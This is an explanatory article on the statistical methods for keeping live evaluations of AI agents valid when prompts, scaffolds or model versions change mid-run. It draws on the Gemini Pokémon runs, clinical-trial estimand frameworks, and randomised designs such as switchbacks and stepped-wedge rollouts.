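# Keeping live evaluations of AI agents valid when prompts, scaffolds and model versions change during the run

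## What can change while an agent is being evaluated live

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. Developers usually measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A live evaluation instead measures an agent in real use, often over weeks or months. During that time, the team running the agent rewrites its instructions and repairs the software around it, the company that supplies the model releases a new one, and users start asking for different things. The result may therefore cover several different agents, and readers can't easily tell which of them it describes. Much of the method for live evaluations comes from clinical researchers, who also sometimes have to alter a study while it is running.

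Gemini Plays Pokémon, a hobby project, is a well-documented example. On March 28, 2025, Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, began streaming Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played the video game Pokémon Blue. Zhang wanted to build, in front of an audience, the software that a language model needs to finish the game, and he kept changing it as difficulties arose. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model finished the game after 813 hours. A second run, which Zhang started on May 22 with the finished software and a newer release of the model, took 406.5 hours.

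Several changes could explain why the second run took half the time. The software had improved, and the model had changed from a March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a May one. Zhang also told the model to play as a complete newcomer in the second run, because in the first it had spent many hours hunting for an item that exists only in a remake of the game. Google thinks this instruction helped with such delusions but may have hurt elsewhere. The second run also went through an optional dungeon, probably the hardest in the game, that the first had skipped. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon* linked the faster time to Zhang's "tweaking". Google found that progress changed a great deal when the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced 2.5 Pro in the same software. That is good evidence that the model can matter, but weak evidence about the difference between two releases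 of 2.5 Pro.

Leaving aside the prompt and the route, two pieces of software and two models make four possible pairings, and Zhang ran two of them. Isolating the effect of the software requires running both pieces of software with the same model, and isolating the effect of the model requires running both models with the same software. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent skills, follows this rule. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that a change of software can reverse the ranking of models, so the missing results can't be inferred by assuming that the two effects add up.

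Luck is the other difficulty, since Zhang had only one run of each kind. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 several times through the opening stretch of Pokémon Emerald with the same software. Its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes, a factor of more than three. Chance can therefore produce a twofold gap between two single runs. Gemini's gain may still have been real, because Sonnet 4.5 was the most erratic of the five models they tried and some of the luck may even out over a whole game. A single run has the same weakness even when nobody intervenes. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) ran four agents that won the game in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The researchers could stop the run at any time but never had to intervene. The result establishes that the agents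 can win, but not how often or how long it usually takes.

On the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang asks readers not to consider it a benchmark. Zhang later raced two Gemini models against each other on stream (*Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*), which at least removes the difference in dates between their runs.

### Names for the parts

From here on, *agent* means the language model together with everything that lets it carry out tasks over many steps. The software around the model is the *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines the scaffold as three procedures. The first selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees at each step. The second carries out the model's chosen action and updates the state of the task. The third checks whether to stop, and the loop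 repeats until that check is positive.

Under this definition, changing even a small setting changes the agent. For example, Zhang's scaffold replaced old messages with a summary roughly every 100 actions, and Zhang warned that this number might change. A different number would change what the model sees.

A *session* is one attempt by the agent at one task, from start to finish. The *configuration* is everything that determines the agent's behaviour in a session: the model and its settings, the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, and the infrastructure that serves the model. A *version* is one fixed configuration, and any change to it, however minor, makes a new version. This is stricter than everyday usage. For example, Zhang started the second run on May 17 and restarted it five days later, describing the new run as identical to the abandoned one apart from "minor harness improvements". Under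 this definition, the restarted run was a new version.

The model behind a name can also change during a run. A *snapshot* is a dated model that the vendor means to keep fixed, while an *alias* is a name that the vendor may later point to a different model. The two releases Zhang used had dates in their names, 03-25 and 05-06, but Google also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as gemini-2.5-pro, with no date. A team that records only an undated name cannot later show that two sessions a month apart used the same model.

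Finally, the *measurement window* is the period whose sessions count towards the headline figure. Sessions outside it, such as those from a week of trial use before the official start, may still be informative.

### How a live evaluation differs from a fixed benchmark

In a live evaluation, each request arrives once, from a particular user on a particular day, so a team that fixes a bug in the agent partway through can't repeat the earlier part of the run. Later requests aren't a straightforward substitute, because next month's may be harder or easier. With a fixed benchmark, the team can fix the bug and rerun the agent on the same tasks, losing only the money spent on the first attempt.

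An agent's results can change during a live evaluation even when the agent stays the same, because its opponents may change. Agents that play Pokémon battles are usually tested on a public ranking ladder, where they meet human opponents. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues call the results there "noisy and non-stationary", meaning that they fluctuate and that what they measure drifts. They moved their own evaluation to a separate server, where every agent stays fixed while they rate it. *PokéChamp* (2025) reports testing a battling agent on the public ladder for one week in September 2024, and attributes a difference in performance to shifts over time in the strategies that players favoured.

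Results from the separate server are cleaner, but they no longer measure how the agent plays against members of the public. Evaluators who want to know how an agent performs with real users have to accept some drift and plan for it.

### Terms from clinical trials

Suppose a company evaluates an agent that handles refund requests. The evaluation lasts twelve weeks, with 100 sessions a week, and the company counts failures.

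Before the run starts, the team writes a *protocol*, a plan that sets out what it will measure, compare and analyse, and what it may change during the run. Some protocols forbid changes outright. *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis* (2026), in which an agent runs a pipeline for analysing biological images, bars any change to the pipeline's code or quality thresholds during a run. If the agent finds a defect, it reports it, and the maintainers release a fix for later analyses. Zhang had a rougher rule for the second Pokémon run, which was to intervene only if the system itself left the model stuck, and then to repair the system and start again. An *amendment* is a change to the protocol or configuration made after the run has begun, recorded with its date and the reason for it.

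An *arm* is a group of sessions that receive the same treatment. The refund team might have one arm with the old prompt and another with the new. *Randomisation* means assigning sessions to arms by chance, so that on average each arm has the same proportion of difficult customers. An *interim look* is any analysis of the results before the run ends, including a glance at a dashboard.

The remaining terms describe uncertainty. A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the true figure, computed by a method that produces a range containing the true figure in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95 percent. If the refund agent fails in 12 of 100 sessions, a standard 95 percent interval for its true failure rate runs from about 7 to 20 percent. The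 *false-positive rate* is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. It depends on the whole procedure, so checking the data extra times and making changes in response can raise it, even when each calculation is correct.

### How a change damages the result

The simplest problem with changing an agent during a run is that the average result then depends on when the change was made. Say a refund agent's old prompt fails in 12 percent of sessions and its new prompt in 5 percent, and the run has 1,000 sessions. If the team switches prompts after 300 sessions, it should expect 71 failures, a rate of 7.1 percent. If it switches after 700, it should expect 99, or 9.9 percent. The prompts and users are the same in both cases, so the difference of almost three points comes only from the timing of the switch. Neither figure is the failure rate of either prompt. The 813 hours of the first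 Pokémon run are a similar average over many scaffolds, most of which were used for only part of the game.

Changes to the agent also coincide with other events that can affect its results. If the team installs a new prompt in the week a holiday rush ends, comparing the weeks before and after can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the rush ending. More sessions won't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect. The same problem arises when the model and the scaffold change together, and the resulting error can be large. In the test grid of *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the scaffold moved success rates by 8.5 to 13 points, and changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5.

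The damage is least obvious when the run's own results prompt the change. Near the end of Pokémon Blue, the player has to push boulders through a cave to get through. Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles there on its own but was making slow progress on the others, so Zhang added a tool for them, a second instance of Gemini with a prompt that explained how the boulders move. Some later successes that seem due to the tool might have come anyway, because Zhang also wrote that Gemini could occasionally solve such puzzles without it.

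### Two questions to ask about any change

Changes can be sorted mainly by who made them and whether they were made in response to the run's own results. The table gives an example of each combination. The examples in the vendor's row and the one about users are hypothetical.

| Who made it | Results did not prompt it | Results prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| The team | Zhang restarts the second run to match the relaunch of a rival stream | Zhang adds the boulder tool after slow progress |
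| The vendor | The vendor swaps the model behind an alias on its own schedule | The vendor patches the model after the team reports failures |
| The environment | Players on a public ladder take up new strategies | Users who have seen the agent fail stop sending it hard requests |

What the team can know and do about a change depends largely on who made it. The team can say when and why it made its own changes, and it can postpone them. A vendor's change may come without notice, and a change in the environment nearly always does.

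Some agents now edit themselves, which makes it harder to say who made a change. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates what Zhang had done by hand. At regular intervals, a model checks the recent record of play for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles or failed tool calls, and rewrites the agent's prompt, tools and memory while the game goes on. It seems most sensible to put these edits in the team's row, because the team chose the procedure that makes them. Every edit is clearly a response to recent results.

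### Why it matters that results prompted the change

If the refund agent's true failure rate is a constant 8 in 100, the weekly count of failures will still vary. It will be between 5 and 11 in about four weeks out of five, and 12 or more in roughly one week out of ten. Over a twelve-week run, the chance of at least one week with 12 or more failures is about 73 percent.

If the team rewrites the prompt after a week with 12 failures and the rewrite has no effect, the next week will still average 8 failures, because 8 is the true rate. Nine times out of ten the count will be lower than 12, and the team will believe it has fixed something. The drop is an example of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of the measurement after an unusually extreme one to be closer to the average. If the team rewrites the prompt after every week with 12 or more failures, the weeks that trigger a rewrite will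 average about 13 failures and the weeks that follow will average 8. The useless rewrites will seem to remove more than a third of all failures.

If the team had scheduled the rewrite in advance, say for the start of week six, this illusion would not arise. The week before would also average 8, so a useless rewrite would on average show no gain, though the end of a holiday rush could still distort the comparison. It therefore matters whether the results prompted a change, even when the change itself is the same.

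The more sessions there are, the less chance alone can make the failure rate seem to change. If the true rate is 8 percent and there are 1,000 sessions a week, an observed rate of 12 percent would be more than four standard deviations too high, and chance would be very unlikely to explain it. Agents that work for hours on each task seldom complete that many sessions.

A bad week can also reflect a real rise in failures. The vendor may have swapped the model and raised the true failure rate to 12 in 100. If so, the prompt rewrite fixed a real problem when the rate returned to 8. The weekly counts would look much the same if the bad week were due to chance. To tell the two apart, the team would have to keep a random share of sessions on the old prompt and see whether their failure rate falls too.

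Karten, Zhang and colleagues made roughly this comparison, using separate runs on a minimal scaffold that did not edit itself. In Pokémon Emerald, self-editing helped the strongest model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, which reached every milestone at a median cost of $130, compared with 98 percent of milestones for $215 on the minimal scaffold. The edits were meant to repair failures in the model's own play, but they hurt the much weaker Flash-Lite, which reached 20 percent of the milestones on the minimal scaffold and between 3 and 13 percent with self-editing.

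## Deciding which version, or which process, the result is about

A company runs a customer-support agent for 1,000 sessions and changes it twice during that time. Version A succeeds in 68 percent of its 600 sessions and version B in 80 percent of its 300. Version C, which is still running when the measurement window closes, succeeds in 60 percent of its 100. The company reports the overall success rate of 70.8 percent (708 of 1,000 sessions), but a customer who signs up the next morning gets version C, which succeeded in only 60 percent of its sessions.

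The arithmetic is right, but the company's figure describes the last thousand sessions and the customer wants to know about the next thousand. Statisticians use the word *estimand* for the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. Drug regulators adopted the term in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), guideline E9(R1) of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules for trials. Under the guideline, an estimand specifies the treatment, the patients, the outcome and how the outcome is summarised. For an agent, users and their tasks take the place of patients, and the outcome might be whether a session succeeded. The treatment is harder to define, because it can mean at least four things.

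| What the result describes | Decision it serves | Estimate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The version registered in the protocol at the start | Whether to accept, approve or reinstate that exact version | 68% |
| The latest version | Whether to keep the agent running now, or give it more users | 60% |
| The average over all sessions | Settling accounts for the period, such as costs, complaints and harm to users | 70.8% |
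| The service as maintained under stated rules for changing it | Whether to buy a service that the supplier will go on changing | 70.8%, if every change followed the rules |

ICH addresses comparisons between treatments, but the company faces the same choice whether it reports a success rate or the agent's lead over human staff.

The latest version usually has the fewest sessions, so the estimate that matters most to a new customer is also the least precise. The 95 percent interval for version C runs from about 50 to 70 percent, so C may be no worse than A. The company would need about 370 sessions of C to narrow the margin to five points either side. It could manage with fewer by also using data from A and B, but only by assuming that C resembles them.

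B's 80 percent is not in the table because B was neither the first version nor the last, and a company that puts B in its headline has probably chosen it for its score. ICH wants researchers to define the estimand before they design the trial, and warns that changing it during the trial can reduce the trial's credibility. Without that rule, the company in the example could choose any of four correctly calculated figures between 60 and 80 percent.

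The average over all sessions depends on when the changes happen, as with the refund agent's two prompts, so nobody can say in advance which agent it will describe. Van Lancker, Tarima and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found the same problem with one estimand, or definition of a drug's effect, for a trial that the pandemic interrupted. If 90 percent of the patients had already given their final measurement when the pandemic began, the result would be close to the drug's effect in a world without COVID-19. If most patients joined later, it would be closer to the effect in a world with COVID-19. They conclude that this estimand can help people interpret a disrupted trial but can't be used to plan one. The session average is likewise a poor target for an evaluation protocol, though it fairly describes what happened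 to users.

### Making the rules for change part of what is evaluated

The fourth estimand matches how doctors routinely prescribe. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan for the diabetes drug semaglutide. The patient starts at a set dose, the doctor adjusts it every three months according to listed clinical factors, and the patient stops or switches if serious side effects appear or the drug doesn't work. A patient who stops because of serious side effects has still followed the plan, unlike one who stops because he dislikes his doctor.

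A plan for the support agent might be to start with version A, adopt the vendor's new snapshot once it passes a fixed set of 200 test tasks, withdraw any version that succeeds in fewer than half of its first 100 sessions, and change nothing else. The company follows this plan if it moves from A to B because a new snapshot has passed the tests, but departs from it if it rewrites the prompt because a manager dislikes the agent's tone. The rules have to be specific enough for an outsider to tell these two cases apart. A rule like "we improve the agent as needed" is too loose because any change could be said to follow it.

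Dropping the sessions that follow a departure from the protocol doesn't fix the result. Hernán and colleagues warn that an analysis restricted to patients who kept to the protocol may be biased, because those patients can differ from the rest. Similarly, if a team tends to break its own rules when things are going badly, the remaining weeks will make the agent look better than it is.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the example contains only two updates. Calculated from the number of sessions, the 95 percent interval for the 70.8 percent figure is about 68 to 74 percent. That interval accounts for chance variation among sessions but not among updates, and another period under the same rules might bring two versions as weak as C. A buyer should therefore ask for the range across versions, here 60 to 80 percent, as well as the average. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed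 of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that researchers eventually ask what distribution of effects an AI tutor produces across its versions, pupils and schools, instead of looking for a single effect.

### Translating the strategies in ICH E9(R1)

No plan will cover every change. Clinical trials have a similar problem with what ICH calls *intercurrent events*, which are events after the start of treatment that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist, such as a patient stopping the drug, adding another one, or dying. ICH lists five strategies for dealing with these events, and each corresponds to a different question.

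Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2025), in *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, show how much this matters with two imaginary trials of the same online programme for depression. One trial measures every patient after eight weeks, including those who have quit. The other stops measuring patients when they quit and fills in their missing scores as if those patients had carried on. The first trial estimates what happens when people get access to the programme, while the second estimates what would happen if nobody quit.

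The first trial follows the *treatment policy* strategy, which uses the measurements whether or not the event occurred. When the event is a version change, this means counting every session regardless of version, which gives the session average.

The second trial follows a *hypothetical* strategy. The matching question for the support agent is what version A would have scored over all 1,000 sessions. A's 68 percent is a good estimate only if the last 400 sessions were about as hard as the first 600. The team also has to specify which hypothetical scenario it means. ICH notes that "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, because the medication might be unavailable or the patient might not need it. Similarly, "if the agent had stayed the same" could mean that the team left a fault in place or that there was no fault to repair. Hernán and colleagues object to scenarios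 that could never happen in practice, such as patients continuing a drug despite serious side effects. By the same reasoning, no one needs to know how well an agent would have done over three months if its owners had ignored a dangerous bug.

Under a *composite* strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome. For example, researchers might count a patient who stops because of toxicity as a treatment failure. This suits only a few kinds of version change, such as an emergency patch that cuts off sessions in progress. It seems right to count those sessions as failures, because the users didn't get what they came for. Counting a planned upgrade as a failure would make no sense. Heinrich and colleagues advise reporting each component separately, since the same total can come from very different mixtures of mild and serious failures.

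The *while on treatment* strategy uses only the measurements from before the event. For version A, that means its 600 sessions and the resulting 68 percent. Hernán and colleagues object that this is a rule for handling data and leaves the estimand undefined. The objection has some merit for agents, because the team often decides when a version's record ends. Suppose the refund agent's true failure rate is 8 percent, and the team retires it after the first week with 12 or more failures. Its record would always end on a bad week, so the recorded failure rate would average almost 9 percent over many such runs.

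The fifth strategy, *principal stratum*, restricts the question to patients who would never have the event, whichever treatment they received. It has no useful counterpart when a new version replaces the old one for everyone, because no user would have avoided the change.

A protocol can use different strategies for different events. For instance, it might include all sessions regardless of routine bug fixes, but count any session interrupted by an emergency patch as a failure.

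### Where the analogy with patients breaks down

ICH's intercurrent events happen to individual patients at different times. When one patient quits a drug, similar patients stay on it, and researchers can use their results to estimate what would have happened to the one who quit. An update to an agent can reach every user in the same minute, leaving no later sessions on the old version to learn from unless the team has deliberately kept some running.

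The closest medical precedent is COVID-19, which disrupted whole trials at once. *Statistical Issues and Recommendations for Clinical Trials Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) recommends that most trials already under way keep their original objective, but advises against applying one hypothetical scenario to every kind of disruption. Van Lancker and colleagues define separate effects for a world without the virus and a world that has adapted to it. They note that using early patients to estimate the effect in the adapted world requires assuming that the pandemic didn't change how well the treatment works.

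Even this precedent is imperfect. The pandemic changed the circumstances of patients in both arms but not the drug, much as a holiday rush would affect both an AI agent and the human staff it is compared with. When a vendor swaps the model, the treatment itself changes and the human staff are unaffected.

When a treatment comes in several versions, estimating the effect of the mixture requires weaker assumptions than estimating the effect of any one version, though people often want to know about a single version. According to *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine* (2020), researchers can estimate the overall effect of a treatment "with current versions" if no unmeasured factor influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. To isolate the effect of one version, they need the same to be true of who gets which version. *Identification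 and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) applies this condition separately to every pairing of treatment and version. An agent that changes version on a fixed date is likely to violate this condition, because the date determines the version and may also bring easier or harder requests.

The analogy to a drug trial fits better when a change reaches some users but not other, similar users. This can happen when a company releases a new version to a tenth of its users first, or when an agent rewrites its own notes about each user.

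### The dispute over locking the agent

A team could avoid most of these difficulties by *locking* the agent, which means allowing no changes until the run is over. One team did this in a trial of an AI coach for people who wear smart rings. If the vendor doesn't change the model either, all four estimands describe the same agent. Other people can then repeat the study with the same version, and if the agent does better than a randomised comparison group, only one version could have caused the difference.

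Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015), in *Trials of Intervention Principles*, argue against locking apps and websites that help people change their behaviour, for example to exercise more or manage depression. In their view, locking such an app also locks in its defects. Researchers discover the defects once hundreds of people start using the app, and then have to keep testing something they know is flawed. By the time they publish, the app may be obsolete.

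Mohr and colleagues propose instead to test the principle behind the app and let the software change. Before the trial, the researchers write a *principle statement* that names the app's aim, its behavioural strategies for reaching that aim, and any features that are themselves under test. They can't change anything in the statement, but they can improve the rest of the app if they document each change and judge it together with all the earlier ones. Their example is MyFitnessPal, an app for losing weight through goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback. Adding a barcode scanner would be acceptable, because it only makes logging meals easier. A social network would probably not be, because users might then lose weight because they feel accountable to their friends, which is a different principle.

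Mohr and colleagues also sketch an analysis that compares each version separately with a control group. The model starts with the best version's effect on people who use it fully. It multiplies this effect by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how well the version works compared with the best and one for how much each person uses the app. If full users of the best version lose 5 kilograms and another version's factor is 0.6, full users of that version should lose 3 kilograms. They present the equations as an illustration that needs refining.

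*Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* (Tønning, Kessing and colleagues, 2019) supports their side. Tønning and colleagues reviewed 27 trials and called it "unrealistic" to keep the software stable throughout a trial. Most of the treatments lasted only 4 to 12 weeks per patient, but recruitment took from a few months to several years. Only one trial reported on updates to its app, and none allowed for updates in its statistics. This suggests that trials with nominally locked software often change it without reporting the changes, which is worse than what either side proposes. Yet Tønning and colleagues also say that researchers need to repeat trials with the same intervention, and they found only one such repeat. The original trial was the one that had reported on updates, so "the same" intervention seems not to have required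 identical software.

The main objection to testing principles is that a success doesn't show which build worked. Someone who wants to use the result has to choose a build, and the trial may have combined a good one with two useless ones. A failure is just as hard to interpret, since a sound principle may have had a poor build. Mohr and colleagues concede that a standard analysis that ignores the changes lumps all the versions together. They reply that future users probably won't get any of the tested builds anyway, so knowledge about the principle will be useful for longer. Researchers can also compare versions within the trial, or withhold the principle from some participants to see whether it makes a difference.

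This reply holds to the extent that the principle determines the outcome. In an app that reminds people to log their meals, the principle may determine most of the outcome. We have less reason to expect that of AI agents, because changing the scaffold alone moved success rates so far in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. The support agent's three versions could all satisfy the same principle statement and still differ by 20 points. A team that tests a principle with an agent should therefore publish each version's results as well, and shouldn't treat the overall success as evidence for the next version.

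Harrison and colleagues suggest a middle course: run short randomised trials and repeat them as the product changes. Their first trial lasted four weeks and tested Medly, an AI tutor for science pupils in England, whose maker paid for the study. Pupils with access to Medly scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than pupils who revised on their own, although 31 percent of those who started never took the final test. Harrison and colleagues ask evaluators to document versions, but they don't identify the version of Medly they tested or its underlying models. One trial also can't show how the effect varies between versions, so the proposal to build up evidence through repeated trials remains untested. Keeping one version fixed for a short trial does look practical for agents with enough traffic. At 100 sessions a week, four weeks on one version would give the support company 400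 sessions, enough to estimate that version's success rate to within about five percentage points.

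## Comparisons that hold up when the agent changes

The support company could measure how often a single version succeeds by running it for four weeks. It couldn't tell whether that version does better than human staff or the previous version, because the requests in those weeks may have been unusually easy. To make that comparison, the company needs a *concurrent control*, a comparison group measured over the same dates as the agent, and has to randomise customers between the two groups.

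Randomisation balances the mix of customers, and matching dates mean that a holiday rush or a price rise affects both groups. Subtracting one success rate from the other then removes the effects they share. But if the rush brings many refund requests and the agent is especially bad at refunds, its lead over the staff will shrink. This is a real change in the lead that the company will want to know about.

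### Comparing within each period

A randomised control still works when the agent changes partway through, as long as the analysis treats the periods before and after the change separately. Suppose a company randomly assigns a tenth of sessions to its agent and the rest to human staff. Later it updates the agent and raises its share to half, just as the requests get harder.

| | Agent | Human staff | Agent's lead |
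|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 85 of 100 (85%) | 720 of 900 (80%) | 5 points |
| Period 2 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 275 of 500 (55%) | 5 points |
| Both periods pooled | 385 of 600 (64.2%) | 995 of 1,400 (71.1%) | −6.9 points |

The agent's success rate is 5 points higher than the staff's in each period but 6.9 points lower when the company pools the periods. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because 83 percent of the agent's sessions fall in the harder period, compared with 36 percent of the staff's. Success rates are 25 points lower in that period, so the imbalance lowers the agent's pooled rate by about 12 points relative to the staff's, which more than offsets its 5-point lead. The 95 percent interval for the pooled difference runs from about −11.4 to −2.4 points, so the company would be confident, wrongly, that the agent performs worse than the staff.

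The remedy is to calculate the difference within each period and then average the differences:

difference = w₁(a₁ − c₁) + w₂(a₂ − c₂) + …

Here a₁ and c₁ are the agent's and the control's success rates in period 1, a₂ and c₂ are their rates in period 2, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. Each period in the example has 1,000 sessions, so equal weights are reasonable. The result is a lead of 5 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 9.8.

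A new period begins whenever the version or the share of sessions going to each group changes. A change in share is easy to overlook, but a company that widens a rollout from 10 to 50 percent without changing the agent runs the same risk of misleading pooled figures. If the agent's share had stayed at 10 percent throughout, the pooled figures would also have shown a 5-point lead.

The choice of weights matters when versions differ in quality. Suppose the first version leads the staff by 10 points and the second trails them by 2. Weighting by all sessions gives an average lead of 4 points. Weighting by the agent's own sessions, 100 for the first version and 500 for the second, gives zero, which is the right answer if the goal is the session average for the users the agent served. The protocol should therefore fix the weights in advance.

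Teams that also compare groups of users, as they often want to, should define those groups by what they knew before the run. *MAS4BE* (2026) describes a system that simulates a population of merchants with language models. During its evaluation, 19.6 percent of the merchants changed tier. When the researchers grouped merchants by a snapshot taken afterwards, all four products seemed to improve, probably because the later tiers partly reflected how well each merchant had done in the meantime.

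### Who gets which version

A team can keep some users on the old version only if that version is safe to run and the vendor still serves its model. Keeping only a small group on it also makes the comparison less precise. With 10 percent of sessions on the old version, the team needs about 2.8 times as many total sessions to match the precision of an even split.

Companies are often tempted to end the comparison early. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a 17-day experiment at Alibaba in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers, 302 of whom supervised an AI agent on the chats it was eligible to handle. The day after the experiment ended, the company gave the agent to all workers, which left no concurrent control for any later version.

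A third group can isolate the effect of one part of a system. The field pilot of *MAS4BE* included a group of merchants ranked using everything except the signals from the simulation. That reduced system beat the control by only 0.04 percentage points, while the full system beat the reduced one by 0.54 points. All the groups ran over the same dates, so a change in the market is unlikely to explain the differences.

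Teams should usually assign each user, rather than each request, to a version. A user who gets the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday brings expectations from the first to the second. The usual technique is to run the user's identifier through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for that user. That number determines the version, so a returning user gets the same one.

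Assigning whole users makes the estimate less precise, because sessions from one user tend to resemble each other. If each user has m sessions and the correlation between them is r, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 1,000 sessions give about the same precision as 530 independent ones. The Alibaba experiment produced 680,676 chats, but each worker accounted for about a thousand of them, so its precision depends heavily on the number of workers. Assigning single requests makes sense when no shared person or memory connects them, as when an agent sorts incoming invoices.

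Sometimes even the individual user is too small a unit to randomise. CONCERN is a hospital system that warns staff when a patient may be deteriorating. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, planned to randomise whole wards, because clinicians move around the hospital and randomising by patient or clinician would have let the warnings influence the control group's care.

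Updates can also arrive during long sessions. A session that starts on one version and ends on another is weak evidence about either, so each session should finish on the version it began with. The analysis should also group sessions by start time. Suppose tasks take from an hour to five days. On the day after an update, the new version will have completed only short tasks, which are often the easy ones, while the old version is still working on its longest. Grouping sessions by end time would therefore make the new version look better than it is. The team should wait to compare the versions until every session has ended or reached a fixed time limit.

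### Alternating, staggering and running silently

Two versions can interfere with each other even when they serve different users. If they sell rooms in the same hotel, a room booked through one is no longer available through the other. One solution is a switchback experiment, which switches all users between versions by time block. In a twelve-week run with one-day blocks, a team could pair up similar days, such as two successive Mondays, and toss a coin to decide which gets the new version. Random assignment is safer than strict alternation, which may coincide with a regular cycle in the workload.

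A switchback has only as many independent units as it has blocks, here 84 days, however many sessions each day contains. The blocks also have to be long compared with how long a version's effects last. If the old version annoys a customer on Monday and the customer complains to the new one on Tuesday, the complaint counts against the new version. Discarding data from the first few hours of each block helps with brief effects, but the design is poorly suited to sessions that last several days.

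When every group must eventually get the new version, a team can use a *stepped-wedge* design, which randomises the order in which groups switch. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, chose this design for hospital software because most earlier studies had compared outcomes before and after installation, and other events at the same time may have strongly affected those results. In a stepped-wedge design, the groups that have not yet switched serve as a concurrent control.

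The new version gets most of its sessions late in the run, as in the rollout example, so the analysis has to account for the period. Once the last group switches, there is also no control left. The schedule can be adjusted if necessary. Critical Care Reviews describes a staggered trial of sepsis screening that extended two of its periods from two months to three during the COVID-19 pandemic and excluded some data from wards that had become intensive care units. For an AI agent, a second update halfway through the rollout would be harder to handle, because the groups would then differ in which versions they had used and for how long.

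A team can also run a new version silently, giving it real inputs and logging its outputs without showing them to anyone. CONCERN, which has such a mode, checks nurses' records for signs that they are watching a patient more closely than usual, such as extra notes. Rossetti and colleagues planned a one-year trial of the software in 86 wards, with updates between phases and a silent final phase. Comparing silent and active periods would help show whether warning the staff improves outcomes. However, staff may still behave differently in the silent phase if the earlier warnings taught them what to look for.

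CU Anschutz, the medical campus where one of the researchers works, reports that CONCERN reduced the risk of death by 35.6 percent and the length of stay by 11.2 percent. The risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care rose by 24.9 percent, which the university attributes to staff acting sooner. If the team updated CONCERN as planned, these figures cover several versions of it.

Silent running, in which a new version processes live traffic but its output never reaches users, is much less informative for an agent that acts over many steps than for software that makes a single prediction. If a silent refund agent would have asked for a receipt but the live one offered a voucher, the customer's next message will be about the voucher. From then on, the logged conversation is no longer the one the silent agent would have had. A team can still compare the first actions of both versions and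 check for crashes or forbidden actions, provided it blocks the silent version from issuing refunds. To measure success rates, it has to let the new version deal with real users.

### When the agent inherits a memory

Some agents keep notes between sessions, so a new version may work from notes that its predecessor wrote. This is a form of *carry-over*, a term from trials in which patients take two drugs in turn and the first can still affect them while they take the second. A pause between drugs helps because most drugs wear off, but a pause between agent versions doesn't, because the notes stay until someone or something deletes or overwrites them.

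Suppose the old version of an agent has six months of notes about its customers and succeeds in 78 percent of sessions. The new version succeeds in 80 percent with the same notes and in 70 percent with none. A company that starts the new version with an empty memory will see an 8-point drop and may reject an agent that is 2 points better for existing customers. To compare the versions fairly for those customers, the company should give each version its own copy of the memory when it splits the users. For new customers, both versions should start without any notes about them.

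If both versions share one memory, each will read the other's notes, and useful notes from the new version will improve the old one's results and hide part of the gain. Assigning each user to one version separates notes about individual users, but not general notes, such as a reminder that a certain tool often fails. Giving each version its own copy of the memory would separate both kinds. For the self-editing agents that Karten, Zhang and colleagues tested, the copy would also have to include the prompt and tools.

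In a switchback, the team can swap the agent's memory along with the version. It can also check for carry-over by comparing a version's results in blocks that follow the same version with its results in blocks that follow the other one. If the new version does worse on days after the old version ran than on days after the new one ran, something is probably persisting, either in the agent or in its users.

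### Using controls from earlier in the run

A control group can be expensive, especially if it consists of human staff, so teams may want to reuse control sessions from before the new version was introduced. Medical researchers face the same choice in *platform trials*, which test several treatments against a shared control group and allow researchers to add or drop treatments along the way. When they add a treatment late, the patients already assigned to the control group are its *non-concurrent controls*. Including these patients makes the estimate more precise by enlarging the control group, but they had no chance of being assigned to the new treatment.

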